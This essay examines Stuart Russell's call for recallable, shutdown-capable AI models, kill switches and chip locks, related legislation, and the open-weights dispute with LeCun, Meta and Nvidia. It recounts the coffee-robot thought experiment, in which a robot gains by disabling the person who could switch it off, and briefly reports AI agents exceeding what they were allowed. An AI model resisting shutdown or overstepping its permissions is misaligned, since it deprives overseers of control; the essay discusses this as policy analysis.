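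Other governments would therefore have good reason to refuse the lock, and China, which makes its own AI chips, could leave it out. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need a licence to run. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the think tank said countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip had the mechanism. Russell thought agreement possible because every state wants AI to stay under human control, and he cited nuclear safety and ozone-damaging chemicals as precedents. But a state that wants this can still object to a foreign authority controlling its computers.

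Somebody would also have to decide to use the switch, perhaps before the facts were clear. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that shutting down a system is costly, so even people with a simple kill switch have little incentive to use it. Russell's compulsory recall is a reasonable answer because it takes the decision away from the company that would lose money.

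### Whether this amounts to a ban

With today's computers, Russell's December clause would ban open frontier weights in practice, because no developer can guarantee that every copy will register itself and obey a shutdown order. It would also ban small open models that invent facts about people, because he wanted the basic safety requirements to apply to all AI systems and such models will eventually defame somebody. Hosted chatbots would break the defamation rule too, but their developers could recall them and try again.

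Russell did not call this a ban. He came closest at the hearing during a discussion of election interference, when Bengio said that governments could immediately stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models. Russell, speaking next, said he would "certainly like to support the remarks of the other two witnesses". This endorsement is too general to count as a considered call for a ban, but his "so be it" suggests that he would accept one if developers couldn't meet the standard.

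Until locked chips exist, the only reliable way to control an open model is not to publish it. Russell approves of developers who hold models back. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra.

If chip locks did work, anyone could still download the weights, study them and run the approved version without depending on the developer's servers. But they would need permission to run a modified version, and the freedom to modify a model is much of what people value in open weights.

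### What existing rules require

Lawmakers have mostly avoided requiring developers to shut down copies they don't control. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Its final text would have required developers to be able to fully shut down the covered models and derivatives they controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. To limit the risk from downloaded copies, the bill would have prohibited developers from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable catastrophic harm.

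Russell supported the bill, though it required much less than his own clause. In a letter that August, he, Bengio, Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The narrower law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but has no shutdown requirement.

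The European Union's AI Act goes further. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act does not require copies to register themselves or carry termination code, so even if the Commission made a developer take down its files, it would have no technical means of stopping a copy on a private machine.

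Members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026. Hall reports that it would require developers of advanced AI to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, and that it was still in committee in mid-September. Its effect on open weights depends on what counts as a developer's product. If downloaded copies count, developers could comply only by not publishing the weights. If only the systems they run themselves count, as in SB 1047, developers could publish a model without having to shut down anyone else's copy.

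## The disagreement with Yann LeCun, Meta and other advocates of open weights

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks restricting open models would do more harm than the models themselves. He and Russell do not appear to have debated the question, and their views on it come from separate interviews, speeches and testimony. The nearest exchange was a long argument between LeCun and Bengio on LeCun's Facebook page in 2023, in which Bengio raised the risks of open-source AI platforms, as VentureBeat reported. Russell and LeCun argued in public in 2019, but about whether machines would resist an off switch.

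### The case for openness

LeCun expects people to get nearly everything they read through AI assistants. In CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development*, from December 2023, he objected to leaving such systems to "a small number of companies on the West Coast". At a July 2025 conference, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said people need a choice of assistants with different political and cultural biases for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries can't train a leading model, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values.

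At the same event he argued that open platforms such as Linux are safer because more people look for bugs and fix them. He also thought research moves faster when people can build on each other's work. For example, DeepSeek had learned from Llama, and Meta then learned from DeepSeek.

LeCun would regulate what people do with AI, but not research. According to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, he told Wired in 2023 that regulating research and development makes no sense. Industries that use AI would still have to follow their existing rules, as drug companies do.

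Mark Zuckerberg set out Meta's case in a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His commercial reasons were that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system as it already depended on Apple's phones. He thought outside scrutiny would reduce accidental harm. He also argued that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to check deliberate misuse by small bad actors. He added that secrecy would not keep American models from China, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

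The balance-of-power argument fits cybersecurity best, because a defender with more computing power can find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, but it fits biology badly. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei worried that capable models might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon. He wrote that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, citing the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

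### What outside scrutiny can find

A programmer can fix an error in Linux by reading the faulty line, correcting it and publishing an update, but nobody can read a language model's weights this way. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei called open source a "red herring" that year for this reason.

Outsiders can still learn a lot by experimenting on the weights, and LeCun pointed out that many academic safety studies depended on open models. Russell's own research supports this point. His group found the weakness in superhuman Go programs by training an opponent against KataGo, whose code and weights are public. KataGo's developers then trained new versions to resist the attack, but later research found new attacks that beat them.

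Even a perfect fix would not change the copies of the old weights that people had kept. The value of outside scrutiny is therefore a better argument for giving researchers access than for giving it to everyone. A developer could share the weights only with selected laboratories, but it would then be choosing who gets to criticize its model.

### How near the danger is

LeCun's confidence in openness rests partly on a low opinion of language models. He said in 2025 that they could not reach human-level intelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He thought researchers would need at least five years to get onto a good path. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had been blunter when the company released Llama 2, calling the models "quite stupid" (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models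 are actually*).

Russell agrees with part of this. He told the Senate in 2023 that language models were not general intelligence but "a piece of the puzzle". In February 2026 he still thought the field needed several major breakthroughs, according to podcast notes in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026). But his warnings about open weights mostly concern misuse, which does not require general intelligence. For example, a model can help someone break into a computer without understanding the physical world.

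LeCun conceded something close to this in mid-2026. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he said language models were smart in only two areas, coding and mathematics. Coding is the skill that matters most for hacking. Yet in the same speech he called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very widely overstated". He compared limits on access to restricting the printing press in the 15th century and called them "medieval obscurantism".

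The printing press is a fair comparison for a model that answers questions but a poor one for a model that acts. Someone who reads a book on picking locks still has to learn to do it, while GLM-5.3 can build a working exploit by itself.

LeCun's scepticism had some support in July 2026, when Semafor judged that Kimi K3 fell far short of the best models at finding security flaws. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that the cybersecurity gap between open and closed models had shrunk that year, as Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Import AI 465*. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and the evidence on cyberattacks now favours Russell. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, and LeCun's doubts there are harder to dismiss.

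### The coffee robot

The 2019 debate began when LeCun posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread.

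Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a probability *p* that a person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses a button that disables the person, and pressing doesn't reduce the reward, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

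LeCun answered that nobody competent would leave safeguards out of the objective, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. In the example, a safeguard could be a penalty *c* for pressing the button, so the robot would press it only if *p* were greater than *c*. LeCun also said that Facebook had stopped using clicks as its objective years earlier, which he took as evidence that companies can correct their mistakes. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Bengio suggested that LeCun might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

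Open weights make LeCun's position harder to defend. He relied on people being able to change a machine's objective when something goes wrong, but a developer can do this only to the copies it controls. Someone with a downloaded copy can ignore the correction or set *c* to zero. LeCun's fallback was to build a second machine to neutralise the first, which is close to Zuckerberg's argument about a balance of power.

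Keeping the weights private does not guarantee that a developer can restrain its models either. In November 2026, Russell asked who would stay in control as AI agents gained autonomy. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) noted that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both keep the weights of their best models private, had already gone beyond what they were allowed to do.

### Who has to prove what

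Both men compare AI with aircraft. LeCun said in 2025 that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner was to blow up, because engineers would refine its safety as they had refined jet engines. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and government approval, but that chatbots do not, because the risk of major harm is small. He admitted that designing the guardrails for more capable systems was "not a solved problem".

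Russell draws the opposite lesson, that a model should pass its tests before anyone uses it. Aviation history mostly supports him, since mandatory certification and accident investigation helped make flying safe. LeCun's approach also depends on users asking for approval, which a hospital will do but a ransomware gang won't. LeCun seems to treat publishing weights as sharing research, while Russell seems to treat it as putting a product on the market.

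Astral Codex Ten's August 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a reasonable argument for waiting to restrict open models until they do visible harm. It predicts that AI will make terrorist attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments would panic after the first small disaster and ban whatever caused it. Closed models, which it estimates are about six months ahead, would also give some warning. The essay acknowledges that bioterrorism is rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that there might be no small disaster before a large one.

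A late ban would also not affect copies already downloaded. Governments can reverse a mistaken delay more easily than a mistaken release. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers of the most capable models, but not to demand a mathematical proof that nobody can yet supply.

### A few companies or everyone

Russell has said least about LeCun's main argument. At the 2023 hearing, while questioning Amodei, Senator Hawley called control of AI by "just a handful of companies and governments" a "huge, huge problem". Russell did not take the point up later, and he does not appear to have answered it directly anywhere else.

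In February 2026, Russell accused the large AI companies of gambling with humanity's future (Bove, 2026). He also worries that hundreds of millions of people might absorb one chatbot's point of view, a concern very close to LeCun's. Safety regulation would not necessarily address this concern, because a government could force three companies to make safe chatbots and still leave most of the world with three sets of opinions.

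Bengio came closer to an answer at the hearing. He proposed that several laboratories in allied countries develop defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight, so that superhuman AI would not be held by a single country that might stop being democratic. Russell supported the research in general terms but did not comment on that safeguard.

LeCun's remedy has gaps too. He expects one or two open platforms to dominate, as Linux does, so variety would have to come from people adapting them. A country that adapts someone else's model still depends on that developer for the next one. LeCun's answer to this dependence is Project Tapestry, which held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. Partners would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange updates to its weights, but not their data. If it works, many countries would have a say in the model, but a regulator like the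 one Russell wants would have no single developer to hold responsible.

Much of what LeCun wants might not require frontier weights. A good Estonian assistant does not need to be able to break into computers, and Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But LeCun said at the United Nations that people will use whichever system is best. If the best systems are all closed, a weaker open model may not protect anyone's culture.

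### Meta's retreat and the letter of July 2026

Meta became less committed to openness. A year after his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new risks and that the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Safety may not have been the only reason. Quartz reported that the latest Llama models had disappointed that April and that executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, criticised Meta and OpenAI for closing their models and warned of "digital feudalism", in which users cannot inspect or control the services they depend on.

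LeCun left Meta to start his own company, which is working on AI for the physical world. By January 2026 he was calling Meta's new superintelligence chief, Alexandr Wang, "inexperienced", according to Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026). He later said he had tried to persuade Meta's leaders to play an important role in an international open model, but "that didn't quite fly".

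Meta nevertheless joined the most prominent defence of open weights so far. After Kimi K3 appeared, and while Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026). The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". They call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a release.

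Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI added their names within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Google and OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing their best model. Nvidia gains if more organisations buy chips to run open models, while Anthropic gains if they pay for hosted ones.

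Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He saw no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate businesses were unlikely to be the criminals he worried about. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His position is closer to Russell's than to Huang's, but Russell asks for proof of safety rather than tests, and Amodei did not propose a way to recall copies. Astral Codex Ten described most AI safety organisations as "quietly neutral" on open weights, so Russell's position is unusually strict even among people who share his fears.

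### If Chinese laboratories keep publishing

The practical objection to Russell is that American rules would let China take the lead. David Sacks, a technology investor and critic of AI regulation, argued in August 2026 that a licensing agency would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). LeCun had similarly said a year earlier that closing research would slow the West down, while China's excellent engineers would not be far behind even if they were cut off.

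Russell underestimated Chinese competition in AI in 2023. After a recent visit to China, he told the Senate that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese laboratories had mostly built "copycat systems", and about 40 of 50 prize-winning start-ups he had seen sold mainly to state security, but he added that China intended to lead the world in AI. Three years later, Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, and American firms were already moving to them before Kimi K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

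The open letter that Nvidia published in July calls for the United States to build a strong open ecosystem of its own and warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. From Russell's point of view, more American open models would only add to the problem, because nobody can recall copies of those models either.

Critics are right that an American law alone would not keep dangerous weights off the internet, but American restraint could still delay attackers. The best hosted models are some months ahead of the best open ones, and attackers would have their abilities immediately if American companies published the weights. A delay of a few months is useful to defenders who get early access, but it is much less than Russell wants.

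Anything longer needs China's cooperation. In Shanghai in July 2025, Russell called for less of an "arms race mentality" (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). Amodei also thinks testing would have to be global, and he sees some chance of agreement on biological weapons because they threaten China too. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes such risks seriously, but it still published the weights.
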